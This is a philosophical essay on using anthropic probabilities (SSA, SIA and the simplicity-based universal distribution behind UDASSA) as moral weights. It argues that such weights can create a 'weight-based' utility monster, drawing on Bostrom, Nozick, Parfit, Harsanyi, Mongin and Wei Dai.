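# Anthropic probabilities as moral weights, and the utility monster they create

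## Observers, anthropic probabilities and utility monsters

An anthropic probability is the chance that one is a particular observer, out of all the observers that exist or might exist. Philosophers and cosmologists use such chances to draw conclusions from the bare fact of being somebody in particular. The same numbers can also serve in ethics, as weights: multiply each person's utility by the chance of being that person, add up the results, and prefer whatever makes the sum largest. But some rules for assigning the chances concentrate nearly all of the probability on one being, and then that being's wishes decide the sum, whatever anyone else wants. (In a forum argument from 2013 the being is Felix, the simplest creature that has wishes, and it outweighs mankind.)

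### Guessing which observer you are

The easiest case comes from Nick Bostrom's *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (2002). The world consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and all the prisoners know this. You are one of the prisoners, and the question is what colour your cell is.

Most people answer blue, with 90% confidence, and a betting argument supports them. Exactly ninety prisoners are in blue cells, so if all hundred take the same bet, the group's total gain or loss is fixed in advance. If they price the bet at anything other than 90%, a bookmaker can guarantee that the group loses money by taking the other side.

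The prisoners may have been in their cells since birth, or since the beginning of the universe, and the answer stays the same as long as none of them can tell which cell is theirs. So an anthropic probability expresses uncertainty about your own place in a world whose layout you may know perfectly well, and it doesn't require that a random process put you in a particular body.

Bostrom generalises the lesson into the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which one should reason as if one were randomly selected from all the observers in one's reference class, the group of observers one counts as candidates for being oneself. How wide to draw that group is a long-running problem. SSA is hard to dispute in the dungeon, where everyone knows how many observers there are, but disagreements start when that number is uncertain.

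Bostrom's test case for that is Incubator. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it makes one room with a black-bearded man in it. On heads it makes two rooms, with a black-bearded man in one and a white-bearded man in the other. The rooms are dark, so nobody can see his beard, and everybody knows the set-up. You find yourself in a room, and you might be any of the three men. Because the coin is fair, SSA gives probability 1/2 to being the man made on tails and splits the other 1/2 evenly between the two men made on heads, so each of them gets 1/4.

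The rival answer adds the self-indication assumption (SIA), which says that, other things equal, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Heads yields twice as many observers as tails, so heads gets probability 2/3, and you are equally likely to be any of the three possible men.

| Possible man | Chance under SSA alone | Chance with SIA added |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, black beard | 1/2 | 1/3 |
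| Heads, black beard | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, white beard | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Now the lights come on and you see a black beard, which eliminates the bottom row. Under SSA, the remaining chances of 1/2 and 1/4 rescale to 2/3 and 1/3, so the smaller world is now more likely. Under SIA, you are back at even odds.

Both SIA and SSA have uncomfortable consequences. Bostrom rejects SIA, and his best-known reason is the presumptuous philosopher, which the forum post *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom* reproduces. Physicists have two theories that are equally good on all other grounds. One implies a trillion trillion observers in the cosmos and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, since by SIA the more populous theory is already about a trillion times more likely. SSA leads to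 the Doomsday argument, which applies SSA's tilt towards small worlds to the human race and concludes that we should expect fewer people to come after us than we otherwise would. Anyone who uses anthropic probabilities as moral weights therefore has to rely on a disputed theory.

The choice would also matter for ethics. If we read the table as a list of moral weights, the three men count equally with SIA. Under SSA alone, the lone man counts as much as the other two combined, though he differs from the black-bearded man in the other world only in having no neighbour.

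A factor of two is too small to make a utility monster, but larger factors could come from dividing observers into smaller pieces. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of the same book, Bostrom introduces the observer-moment, a brief time-segment of an observer, and restates SSA for these segments. In his example, Mr. Amnesiac is the only observer who ever lives. He spends two hours in one room and one hour in another, and can't remember how long he has been anywhere. At any moment he should assign probability 2/3 to being in the first room, because two thirds of his observer-moments occur there. It follows that a long life gets more of the probability than a short one. Bostrom also suggests measuring the segments by the amount of experience in them instead of by clock time. A mind running on a faster computer would then have more observer-moments per second than a similar mind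 on a slower one.

So far, every observer-moment has counted equally within its own world. In a footnote, Bostrom asks whether moments with more clarity, intensity or focus should instead get a higher "sampling density". He leaves the question open, but it is the important one for this topic. A rule that weights moments unequally assigns each one a non-negative measure, with a finite total over all of them. Dividing each measure by the total gives a probability. The idea of sampling doesn't limit how uneven the measures can be, and the universal distribution, the rule behind the Felix argument, makes them very uneven by favouring whatever a short computer program can produce.

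### Adding up welfare

Utilitarians judge an act by how much welfare, or utility, it leads to. They disagree about whether utility consists of pleasure, happiness or the satisfaction of wishes. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) lays out this comparison of policies as a grid. The rows are alternative policies, the columns are individuals, human or animal, and each entry is the utility that individual would get from that policy. Total utilitarians add up each row and choose the policy with the largest sum. Average utilitarians divide each sum by the number of individuals before comparing the policies.

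Maximising total utility and maximising average utility recommend the same choice as long as the same individuals exist whatever we choose. They can differ when the choice affects how many people exist, and Nozick thinks both go wrong there. Maximising the total would require us to keep adding people as long as each new person has more utility than everyone else loses by his presence. Maximising the average would allow a man to kill everyone else if this made him ecstatic and so happier than the average had been.

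In Nozick's grid each column counts once, at the same weight as every other. It is possible to drop that restriction and write the value of a policy as

*V* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

where *u* is an individual's utility and *w* the moral weight on it. For a total utilitarian every *w* is 1. For an average utilitarian every *w* is 1/*n*. Someone who weights by anthropic probability sets each *w* to the chance of being that individual, and these chances must add up to one but needn't be equal. Written like this, the sum has two places where a single individual could take it over: a very large *u*, or a very large *w*.

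### Nozick's monster

Nozick's objection to utilitarianism works through *u*. He asks us to suppose that there are "utility monsters" who get "enormously greater gains in utility" from any sacrifice of others than those others lose. Every transfer from us to such a creature then raises the total, so a utilitarian would have to sacrifice all of us to it, which Nozick takes to be plainly unacceptable. (The word is "gains". Quotations often print "sums", as does Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, and this blurs the point a little, because the monster's claim rests on what it would get out of the next resource and not on how happy it is already.)

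Utilitarians have two standard replies. The first is that each extra unit of a resource usually benefits a person less than the last, as a fifth meal in a day matters far less than the first. Utilitarians therefore usually favour sharing, even though they attach no value to equality as such. Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) uses this to dismiss the monster as a problem for political philosophy, because small improvements for a hundred other people outweigh whatever utility a trillionaire loses. Barta develops the point by classifying monsters according to the curve that relates their utility to the goods they consume. A monster whose curve is a steep straight line always takes everything. If the curve flattens out, the next unit eventually does more good elsewhere. If it peaks at some finite quantity, everybody can reach their own best level when there are enough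 goods.

The other reply concerns how good a life can be. In the case Parfit (1984) discusses in *Reasons and Persons*, several billion people live on starvation rations while the monster consumes the rest, and a small fraction of its resources would relieve their misery. Parfit points out that for this to be the best distribution, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as that of the luckiest person you know. He thinks it fair to reply that we can't imagine such a life even dimly, and that this weakens the example. If we could imagine it, the monster might seem god-like to us, and we might feel less sure of our right to equality with it. Parfit doesn't consider this a complete answer, though, because he thinks even a case that would require different laws of nature can be a partial test of a moral principle.

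Both replies are about *u*. According to them, real creatures can't turn resources into welfare at the rate the monster needs, or can't hold that much welfare. The replies seem fairly good as answers to Nozick.

### A monster of ordinary welfare

Parfit himself shows how to avoid the problem of imagination. He describes an enormous population, Z, whose members all have lives barely worth living. It is easy to imagine such a life, and a very large number of them. If Z is large enough, its total happiness exceeds that of ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit calls this the Repugnant Conclusion and describes Z as "another Utility Monster", whose total happiness is so large because of the number of lives rather than their quality.

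Z contains many people, but *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (Briggs and Nolan 2015) describes a case in which the large number attaches to what looks like one person. Six people are about to share a cherry pie. The first slice is worth 32 units of utility to whoever eats it, the second 16, and each later slice half as much as the one before, so a whole pie is worth 63 to a single eater. One slice each is clearly best. Then one of the six mentions that doctors will split him into a hundred separate people next week. On a view of personal identity that David Lewis and others have defended, those hundred people already exist and share one body until the split. If he eats the whole pie, each of the hundred gains 31 units, for a total of 3,100, while the other five lose 160 between them, so maximizing utility means giving him the whole pie.

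Average utilitarians can't escape by dividing. With equal shares each of the 105 people has 32 units, and if the man with the appointment eats everything the average is 60. (The paper prints other figures for the averages, 29.52 against 16, and reaches the same verdict.)

This pie-eater enjoys pie exactly as much as the others do. His returns diminish as fast as theirs, and a whole pie gives him less than twice the pleasure of a single slice. He wins because the calculation multiplies his modest pleasure by a hundred. Briggs and Nolan can at least say that the hundred stands for a hundred people with equal claims, so no one is privileged over anyone else. That defence isn't available for a being that owes its factor to an anthropic probability, because there may be only one of it and it would still count as many.

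It is worth having names for the two creatures. A welfare-based monster, like Nozick's, gets far more welfare than anyone else out of what it consumes. A weight-based monster gets an ordinary amount, and a large factor multiplies that amount before the adding starts. Suppose that some good can go either to the monster or to a thousand ordinary people, who would each get one unit of welfare from their share. Writing weight first and welfare second:

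Welfare-based: 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000, against 1,000 × (1 × 1) = 1,000

Weight-based: 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000, against 1,000 × (1 × 1) = 1,000

The totals are identical. In terms of anthropic probability, the rule in the lower line gives you a 99.9% chance of being the monster and about a one-in-a-million chance of being any particular one of the others.

In *Sharing the world with digital minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) draw nearly the same distinction when they consider what future digital minds might be able to claim from us. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources a super-beneficiary, and a being with superhuman moral status a super-patient. The weight-based monster is closer to the super-patient, but we would normally expect a higher moral status to rest on something admirable or at least morally relevant about the being, whereas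 a high anthropic probability need not.

One reply to Nozick appeals to diminishing returns. To test it on the weight-based monster, suppose everyone's welfare, including the monster's, grows with the logarithm of what they consume, which is a common way to model such returns. The weighted sum is then largest when each party's share of the resources is proportional to its weight. With the numbers above, the monster gets 99.9% of everything and the thousand people divide the remaining thousandth. The monster's returns diminish just as ours do, but this makes almost no difference because the factor of a million applies to every unit it consumes. If the monster is easy to satisfy completely, it stops taking resources once it has had enough, and the rest of us might live quite happily alongside it. But that depends on what it happens to want, and we have no protection if its wishes are expensive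 or conflict with ours.

Limiting how much welfare one being can have works even less well. If everyone's welfare must stay between 0 and 1, Nozick's monster is no longer a problem, because it can gain no more than one other person can lose. But a being with a weight of a million needs to gain only slightly more than a thousandth of that range to outweigh a thousand people, each with a weight of 1, who fall from the best possible life to the worst. The limit also preserves that being's advantage, because it stops the others from making up for their lower weight with more welfare.

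Parfit doubted that we can imagine a utility monster's life. That doubt doesn't apply here either, because this monster's life can be completely dull. Its unusual feature is the weight that multiplies its welfare, so a utilitarian who wants to resist the conclusion has to explain why the chance of being someone shouldn't be that weight.

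## Why the chance of being someone might count as moral weight

The best-known argument for bringing such chances into ethics comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1953 and restated it in 1955. Suppose you had to choose between two ways of organising a society without knowing which of its members you would be. Even if you were entirely selfish, you'd have to consider everyone's interests, because anyone's might turn out to be yours. Harsanyi held that a preference formed this way is impersonal, as a moral judgement should be.

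### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's "impartial observer" knows everything about the society except her own place in it, and she has the same chance of landing in each place. She also follows expected utility theory. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, this means that we can give each possible outcome a number, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add up the results, and she will prefer whichever prospect has the higher sum. In a society of *n* people her chance of being any one of them is 1/*n*, so the society is worth this much to her:

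(1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ

This is the society's average utility. An observer who cares only about herself therefore chooses exactly as an average utilitarian would.

*The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) contrasts Harsanyi's observer with one that another economist, William Vickrey, sketched in 1945. Vickrey's observer doesn't know what her income will be, but she judges every income by her own tastes. Harsanyi added in a 1955 footnote that his observer must judge each position by the tastes of the person who holds it. If she might be somebody whose religion forbids pork, she has to value a meal of pork as that person would. A human observer would probably see nothing attractive in the life of Felix, a minimal creature with one or two wishes. But if she might be Felix, Harsanyi's version requires her to set that opinion aside and value the satisfaction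 of those wishes as Felix does.

### Unequal chances

Harsanyi says little to defend the equal chances. Mongin finds two steps in the argument, one from impartiality to ignorance of who you are, and another from ignorance to an equal chance of being anyone. He thinks neither is compelling and the second is especially easy to attack, because it relies on the principle of insufficient reason, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made the "veil of ignorance" famous, also saw no objective ground for assuming an equal chance of being anybody. He concluded that people behind the veil shouldn't use probabilities at all. If Rawls is right, nobody behind the veil has any particular chance of being Felix, so the veil can't produce a utility monster.

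Mongin keeps the probabilities and drops the requirement that they be equal. If *p*ᵢ is the observer's chance of being person *i*, the rest of Harsanyi's reasoning goes through as before, and the society is worth

*V* = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

This is the weighted sum from the previous section. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* reports Harsanyi's view that it would be irrational to weight people unevenly, since equal weights maximise expected utility for someone who doesn't know who she is. But they do so only because she is equally likely to be anyone, so if the chances differed, equal weights would be irrational by the same standard.

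The argument about Felix starts from a case with two people, in which you have a 60% chance of being Alice and a 40% chance of being Bob. To see what difference this makes, suppose you must pick one of two policies:

| Policy | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 14 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 |

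In a change from A to B, Alice loses 6 units and Bob gains 8. A utilitarian who counts them equally makes the change. Someone who weights them by the chance of being each person, 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, doesn't, because the expected loss is 3.6 and the expected gain is only 3.2. Since Alice's chance is one and a half times Bob's, his gain has to be more than one and a half times her loss to justify the change. If her chance were a million times his, his gain would have to be more than a million times her loss.

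Mongin also shows how an observer's preferences could reveal such chances. She first compares the two policies with stated odds, such as a fair coin deciding whether she is Alice or Bob, and her preferences show how she compares their utilities. With the numbers in the table, she prefers B. She then compares the policies again with no odds stated. If she now prefers A, she must be acting on a chance of more than four in seven of being Alice, because at exactly four in seven a loss of 6 to Alice balances a gain of 8 to Bob. Mongin proves that, under his assumptions, these two kinds of preference fix her implied chances uniquely. He expects the chances to be unequal usually, and he accepts that a form of inequality then "appears to be justified in retrospect", however unpalatable that may seem.

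### The theorem that leaves the weights open

Harsanyi's 1955 paper contains a second argument, the aggregation theorem, which doesn't rely on a veil of ignorance or on a chance of being anyone. It assumes that individuals and society both rank risky prospects according to expected utility theory, and that society prefers one state of the world to another whenever it is better for someone and worse for no one. Society must then rank states by what *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem* calls "some weighted sum" of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) tie its result more closely to classical utilitarianism, but concede that they haven't shown the weights to be equal. Karni and Weymark (2023) get equal weights by rescaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 and adding a separate axiom of impartiality.

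So weights of 60 to 40, or even a million to one, are as compatible with Harsanyi's premises as equal weights. Moreover, a person's preferences among risky prospects don't determine the unit for measuring their utility. If we multiply Felix's utilities by a million and divide Felix's weight by a million, the ranking of policies stays the same. A monster that dominates because of its weight can therefore be redescribed as one that dominates because of its welfare. To distinguish the two, we need a common scale for comparing people's welfare and a source for the weights that doesn't depend on the choice of units. Anthropic probability is an attractive candidate for that source, because it has nothing to do with how much anybody enjoys anything.

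### Branch weights

In 2007 Nick Bostrom and the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed this use of anthropic probability in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a blog post about a different problem. Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an immense number of people. The number is too large to write out in digits, but a very short formula defines it. If we judge the probability of a hypothesis by the length of its shortest description, the threat is improbable, but not nearly improbable enough to offset the number of victims, so it seems you ought to pay.

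Dai proposed weighting the victims unequally. Each person would get a measure that shrinks as the information needed to describe and locate that person grows, so the measures of all the people in a universe can't add up to more than the probability of that universe. He argued that some discount of this kind was unavoidable, because without it expected utilities don't converge to a finite value.

Suppose the *n*th hypothesis has probability 1/2ⁿ and puts 4ⁿ lives at stake. The expected loss from it is 2ⁿ lives, so each hypothesis matters more than the one before and the total grows without limit. On Dai's proposal, the lives in the *n*th hypothesis have a combined measure of at most 1/2ⁿ, so the whole series adds up to no more than 1. This is a reason to want weights with a finite total, but it doesn't determine which weights to use, as Dai acknowledged. It also doesn't require the weights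 to be chances of being someone.

Dai used an analogy with quantum mechanics to argue that the chance of being someone might count as moral weight. According to the many-worlds interpretation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* describes it, every possible outcome of a quantum experiment occurs, each in a different world, or branch. Each branch has an amplitude, a number whose squared size equals the probability that physicists would ordinarily give to that outcome. Dai argued that anyone who accepts this picture already has to discount her future selves by the weight of the branch they are in, and that an altruist can extend the practice to other people.

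It's hard to do without discounting a successor's welfare by the weight of their branch. Suppose an experiment will split the world into branches with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and you can give either 2 units of welfare to your successor in the heavy branch or 10 to your successor in the light one. An ordinarily prudent person would choose the 2, which is worth 1.8 in expectation, over the 10, which is worth 1. If your two successors counted equally, you would have to choose the 10, and in similar cases you would keep choosing unlikely large gains over likely smaller ones that are worth more in expectation.

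Yudkowsky asked where this "mysterious" measure comes from. Dai asked in return why Yudkowsky valued the people in the heavier branch more. Dai said he didn't know the answer himself, and that if he did, he would probably also know whether it was right to discount people by the information it takes to describe them. Yudkowsky mentioned mangled worlds, Robin Hanson's conjectured way to recover the quantum probabilities by counting worlds. Dai thought this couldn't be Yudkowsky's reason, because Yudkowsky was surely much more confident that people in heavier branches matter more than that Hanson's physics is correct.

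Bostrom agreed with Dai about the branches, writing in the same thread that it seems right to use the squared amplitude both for the probability of finding oneself to be a given observer and for the moral importance of that observer's well-being. He was more cautious about using a measure based on computer programs to extend the idea to infinitely many observers, and wanted to see that measure in detail before accepting it.

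I think the step from weighting branches to weighting people is larger than the analogy suggests. Everyone in the same branch has the same branch weight, so squared amplitudes never give Alice more weight than her neighbour Bob. Before the experiment, Alice and Bob can also each regard the weights as their own chances of getting each outcome. They have the same odds, and neither has to give anything up for a more probable person.

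### From chance to weight and back

Dai also had two direct arguments for using the same measure as both anthropic probabilities and moral weights. The first, the weighted version of Harsanyi's argument, starts from the probabilities. If people behind a veil of ignorance know their chances of being each person, they will all want those chances to serve as the moral weights, because this maximises their expected utility.

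The second argument starts from the moral weights. When decisions have no externalities (each person's choice affects only himself), people will bring about the best overall result if they treat the weights as their chances of being each person and then follow their own interests. Suppose A has a moral weight of 3 and B has a weight of 1. They sit in identical dark rooms, and neither knows which of the two he is. Each must press one of two buttons, and because they have the same information and reason alike, they press the same one. The left button gives its presser 1 unit of welfare if he is A, and the right button gives its presser 2 units if he is B. The weighted sum of welfare is 3 if both press left and 2 if both press right. A selfish man who gives himself a 3/4 chance of being A expects 0.75 units from the left button and 0.5 from the right, so he presses left, which also gives the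 higher weighted sum. If he thought the chances were even, he would expect 0.5 and 1, and he would press right.

Each argument assumes one of the two uses and derives the other. The arguments show that the uses fit together, but they don't give someone who doubts both a reason to accept either.

Bostrom's dungeon has ninety prisoners in blue cells and ten in red ones. The betting argument for a 90% chance of being in a blue cell adds up the prisoners' winnings and losses, counting a dollar the same whoever wins it. Now suppose each prisoner in a red cell counts nine times as much as a prisoner in a blue one. If all hundred buy a ticket that pays a dollar to holders in blue cells, the weighted winnings are 90 dollars and the weighted cost is 180 times the price, so the fair price is 50 cents instead of 90. A bookmaker could take plenty of money from prisoners who traded at that price, but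 the group loses only if we count their dollars equally. The betting argument for 90% therefore depends on equal weights and can't be used to support unequal ones.

### One observer or two

Bostrom's more specific objection was about a simple universe with two very similar observers and no quantum branches. He would give each observer a probability of 1/2, since he rejects SIA, the assumption that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. But he wrote that each appears to have a moral weight of 1. He asked Dai whether the proposal depended on SIA, or whether Dai meant to capture average rather than total utilitarianism.

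The choice between weights of 1/2 and 1 matters only when we compare populations of different sizes. Suppose we can create either one person with a utility of 10 or two people with a utility of 6 each. With weights of 1, the sums are 10 and 12, so creating two people is better. If the weights are instead chances that add up to 1 within each world, each of the two people gets a weight of 1/2. The sums are then 10 and 6, and creating one person is better. Someone who rejects SIA and uses the chances as weights is therefore an average utilitarian.

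Dai replied that his proposal does require SIA. If one universe has one observer and another has two, all equally complex, each of the three possible people gets a weight of 1/3, as in Incubator. In the example the sums become 10/3 and 12/3, so the two people again have the larger sum, as total utilitarians would want.

Under his version of SIA, though, the measures of the observers in the second universe couldn't add up to more than the measure of that universe, even if there were infinitely many of them. The presumptuous philosopher, who is sure of the more populous theory before anyone has done the experiment, therefore can't favor that theory as strongly as he could under unrestricted SIA. The same limit applies to the ethics, so a universe can't gain unlimited moral weight just by adding people.

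Yudkowsky wondered whether this amounted to average utilitarianism. He asked whether adding one very happy person to a universe of a hundred super happy people would be a net loss. Dai said it wouldn't, because the newcomer doesn't increase the information needed to locate the other hundred and so doesn't reduce their measures. His rule behaves like total utilitarianism here, but that result requires SIA, which Bostrom doesn't accept.

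### Counting the measure twice

Dai also warned that someone who uses a measure both as a probability and as a moral weight can easily count it twice in the same decision. In his example, there are two universes with one observer each, and the second observer has twice the measure of the first. You are one of the two, and you win a prize if you guess correctly which universe you are in. Guessing "second" is twice as good as guessing "first", because the measure should enter only once, either as the probability or as the weight. Someone who gives the second universe a 2/3 chance and also treats a prize there as twice as important counts the measure twice, and gets a factor of (2/3 × 2) ÷ (1/3 × 1) = 4.

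The mistake can change what you ought to do. Suppose a correct guess of "first" is worth 3 units and a correct guess of "second" is worth 1. Guessing "first" wins by 3 to 2 with the correct factor of 2, but loses by 3 to 4 with a factor of 4. The error would be much larger with a utility monster, because the mistake squares the ratio of the measures. A being with a million times your measure would count a trillion times as much as you, instead of a million times.

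To avoid the confusion, Dai recommended looking at decisions from outside. People would ask whether they prefer that everyone in their position, with the same perceptions and memories, chose one option or the other, instead of asking which universe they are probably in. In the example, a policy of guessing "second" benefits an observer with a measure of 2, and a policy of guessing "first" benefits one with a measure of 1. This comparison doesn't use the probability of being either observer, and the measure seems to represent how much to care about each one. Dai thought the method might work only for people who believe that all possible universes exist, as in the physicist Max Tegmark's multiverse. Others may need both anthropic probabilities and moral discounts, and they have to watch for the extra factor.

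### Equal standing behind the veil

Using the measure correctly doesn't explain why Bob should count for less than Alice. Mongin distinguishes two ideas of impartiality. One is that an impartial judge doesn't know which person she is, and the other is that she treats everyone equally. Harsanyi's equal chances satisfy both, so the difference is easy to overlook. The 60/40 case satisfies only the first, because the observer doesn't know who she is and has no special tie to Alice, but still favours Alice's interests over Bob's.

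We could insist on equal chances because Alice and Bob deserve equal treatment. Mongin objects that this begs the question, because it assumes the equal weights that the argument was supposed to derive. The objection seems right as a criticism of a proof of utilitarianism, but it doesn't count against equal weights themselves, and Mongin says that equal treatment has independent moral support. Someone who believes in equal standing can keep that belief while denying that it comes from the veil.

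Harsanyi's observer is also a device for being fair. Real people who make moral judgements usually know who they are and imagine otherwise in order to be fair, so they can choose the imaginary odds to suit that purpose. Two people who toss for the last seat in a lifeboat want a fair coin, even if some more natural process would favour one of them by 60 to 40. An anthropic probability is meant to be an accurate estimate of something you don't know, and an accurate estimate isn't automatically the right one to use when the aim is fairness.

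A defender of the weights might answer that uncertainty always affects how much we should do for people. If there is only a 40% chance that Bob is inside a burning building, we have less reason to send a firefighter to his room, because the firefighter may find nobody there. But in the original case Alice and Bob both certainly exist, so help for Bob is certain to reach someone, and the 40% is only the chance that you are that person. This gives you a selfish reason to care less about Bob. The reason gets stronger if you discover that you are Alice, because Bob's weight then falls from 0.4 to zero, but nobody thinks that he loses his moral claims when Alice learns who she is.

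The defender can reply that the weights should be set behind the veil, before anyone learns anything. That keeps Bob's weight at 0.4, but it brings back the question of why those odds, rather than fair ones, belong behind the veil. A better defence would be that a person with a low measure exists to a lesser degree, so helping him is like sending a firefighter to a room that may be empty. This is a substantial claim about what exists, and the veil of ignorance provides no evidence for it, though the quantum branches make it tempting.

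Dai's claim that everyone behind the veil would want to use the chances as weights also assumes that they all agree on the chances. Mongin's observers may disagree, since each has her own probabilities. An observer who gives herself a 60% chance of being Alice picks policy A in the table above. One who puts the chance at 30% picks B, by 8.2 to 4.4. Both reason correctly from their own probabilities, but they have no common set of moral weights. To get one, they would need a measure that every rational person ought to share. Dai proposed one that depends on how short a program can produce the observer.

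## How simplicity gives an observer more weight

Dai's measure comes from a branch of mathematics that Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s to study simplicity and prediction. The measure gives more weight to objects that shorter computer programs can produce. The weight rises steeply as the program gets shorter, so an observer who is only slightly easier to describe than you are can count for much more.

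### Measuring simplicity in bits

A program is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and the description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a short description, because the program needs only an instruction to print a zero and the number of repetitions. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no such short description. There are few short programs, so fewer than one string in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

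To get from lengths to probabilities, take a universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. The first bit agrees with a given program half the time and the first two agree a quarter of the time, so a whole program of *L* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ. By convention no program is the beginning of another. The computer can then tell where each program ends, and the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1. The universal distribution gives each object *x* the probability that the computer will output it:

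*m*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* that output *x*

Suppose a toy computer has only four programs. The programs 0 and 110 print "cat", 10 prints "dog" and 111 prints "fish". The cat's measure is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, the dog's is 1/4 and the fish's is 1/8. Most of the cat's measure comes from its shortest program. The same is roughly true on a universal computer, even though adding useless steps gives every object infinitely many programs. Hal Finney, a programmer who wrote several early accounts of the theory, therefore uses the rule of thumb in *Summary of UDASSA* that an object's measure is about 1/2 to the power of its description length.

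By this rule, each bit that drops out of the shortest program doubles the measure.

| Bits saved | Measure multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Other rules also favour simple things, but the universal distribution has a mathematical property that Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, considers decisive. If a computer could follow some other rule for assigning probabilities to strings, and the rule takes *k* bits to write down, then the universal distribution gives every string at least about 2⁻ᵏ of the probability that the rule gives it. So if you start from the universal distribution and the other rule turns out to be right, you will have underrated the probability of any string by a factor of at most about 2ᵏ. Finney thinks this makes the universal distribution a natural choice, "perhaps the only natural choice",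 when you have no information to go on.

### From strings to observers

An observer-moment has to be represented as a string before it can have a measure. The wiki page *UDASSA* suggests imagining a scan of your brain at this instant, written out in some standard format. The measure of the moment is the measure of that very long string.

On a mailing list in the late 1990s, Dai considered this idea alongside two alternatives that first give each world a probability according to its simplicity (Dai 1998, *possibilities for I and Q*). In one alternative, every observer-moment in a world gets the world's full probability, so extra observers add to the total much as they do under SIA. Dai discarded this one immediately because of what he called counting worlds. A tiny program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever will eventually print the code for every possible experience, and a world with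 so many moments would take nearly all the probability. In the other alternative, the moments in a world share its probability equally, as under SSA. Neither alternative works for a world with infinitely many observer-moments. Dai's remaining option was to apply the universal distribution directly to the moments. He noted that this was also less sensitive to what we count as an observer, since nobody has to count the observers in a world before dividing its probability.

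Finney later summed up his version of this option as "Universal Distribution" plus "absolute self selection assumption", or UDASSA. The absolute self selection assumption is Bostrom's self-sampling assumption applied to observer-moments. According to UDASSA, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from the universal distribution.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented the theory in April 2011. According to the reconstruction on the wiki page *UDASSA*, after Christiano published the idea, Dai commented that it used to be his own main approach to anthropic reasoning, and Christiano added a note that the two theories were exactly the same. By then Dai had given up UDASSA for updateless decision theory, in which you choose a policy for everyone in your position and don't need to estimate which of them you are.

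### A world and an address

The most obvious program for an observer-moment, called a direct program, contains the whole brain scan and prints it. For a human brain, it would probably be billions of bits long. Finney suspected that most of the measure of observers like us comes from a different kind of program, which has two parts. The first generates a universe in which observers evolve, and the second, the locator, finds one observer-moment in that universe and outputs it. (The pair is nicknamed "world and claw", after the grabbing arm in an arcade machine.) This program could be much shorter than the direct one, just as a formula for pi and a starting place are much shorter than a billion digits of pi written out.

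A locator might need only about 340 bits to specify a brain's place and time. The visible universe has about 2²⁷⁷ times the volume of a human brain, so 277 bits are enough to pick out one brain-sized region, and another 62 or so pick out a particular tenth of a second since the Big Bang. The locator also needs instructions for translating the particles in that region into the standard format. Nobody knows how long those instructions are, but people with similar brains can all use the same ones.

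Christiano described observers in the same two parts in 2011. He reasoned that anyone who looks for the simplest explanation of their own experiences will end up with a lawful external universe and a description of where they are in it. He has since said that he didn't mean to endorse the picture in any straightforward sense, and there are reasons to hesitate. A brain scan is a particular string of bits, and there may be ways of compressing it that nobody has thought of, so the shortest program that produces it might not generate a world. Even if it does, its two parts needn't be separate. For example, if the bits of the world's own program happened to contain your coordinates, the locator could reuse them and would need almost no bits of its own.

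Finney (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, uses the counting program to explain why Dai counts the address. That program is tiny and its output contains your observer-moment, but to find the moment you have to give the number that encodes it, and this number is as long as the brain scan. The counting program plus the address is therefore no shorter than the direct program, so counting worlds are no longer a problem. Finney also considers a vat of water as big as his brain. Its molecules collide so many times that some selection of the collisions matches the firing of his neurons exactly. But a program that made the selection would need something like a full simulation of his brain, so the water adds practically nothing to his measure.

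Finney admitted that this was counterintuitive, since a mind "doesn't know" whether its surroundings are full of noise and should be equally conscious either way. He accepted the discount because he already accepted that short programs contribute more, and a penalty for being hard to find seemed no worse. He also conceded that penalties for long running times or large outputs would be about as plausible, and that there seems to be no reason to prefer one measure over the others. This may be good enough as an answer to the counting program, but it is a much weaker reason to care less about someone, because being hard to find doesn't make a person's pain any less severe.

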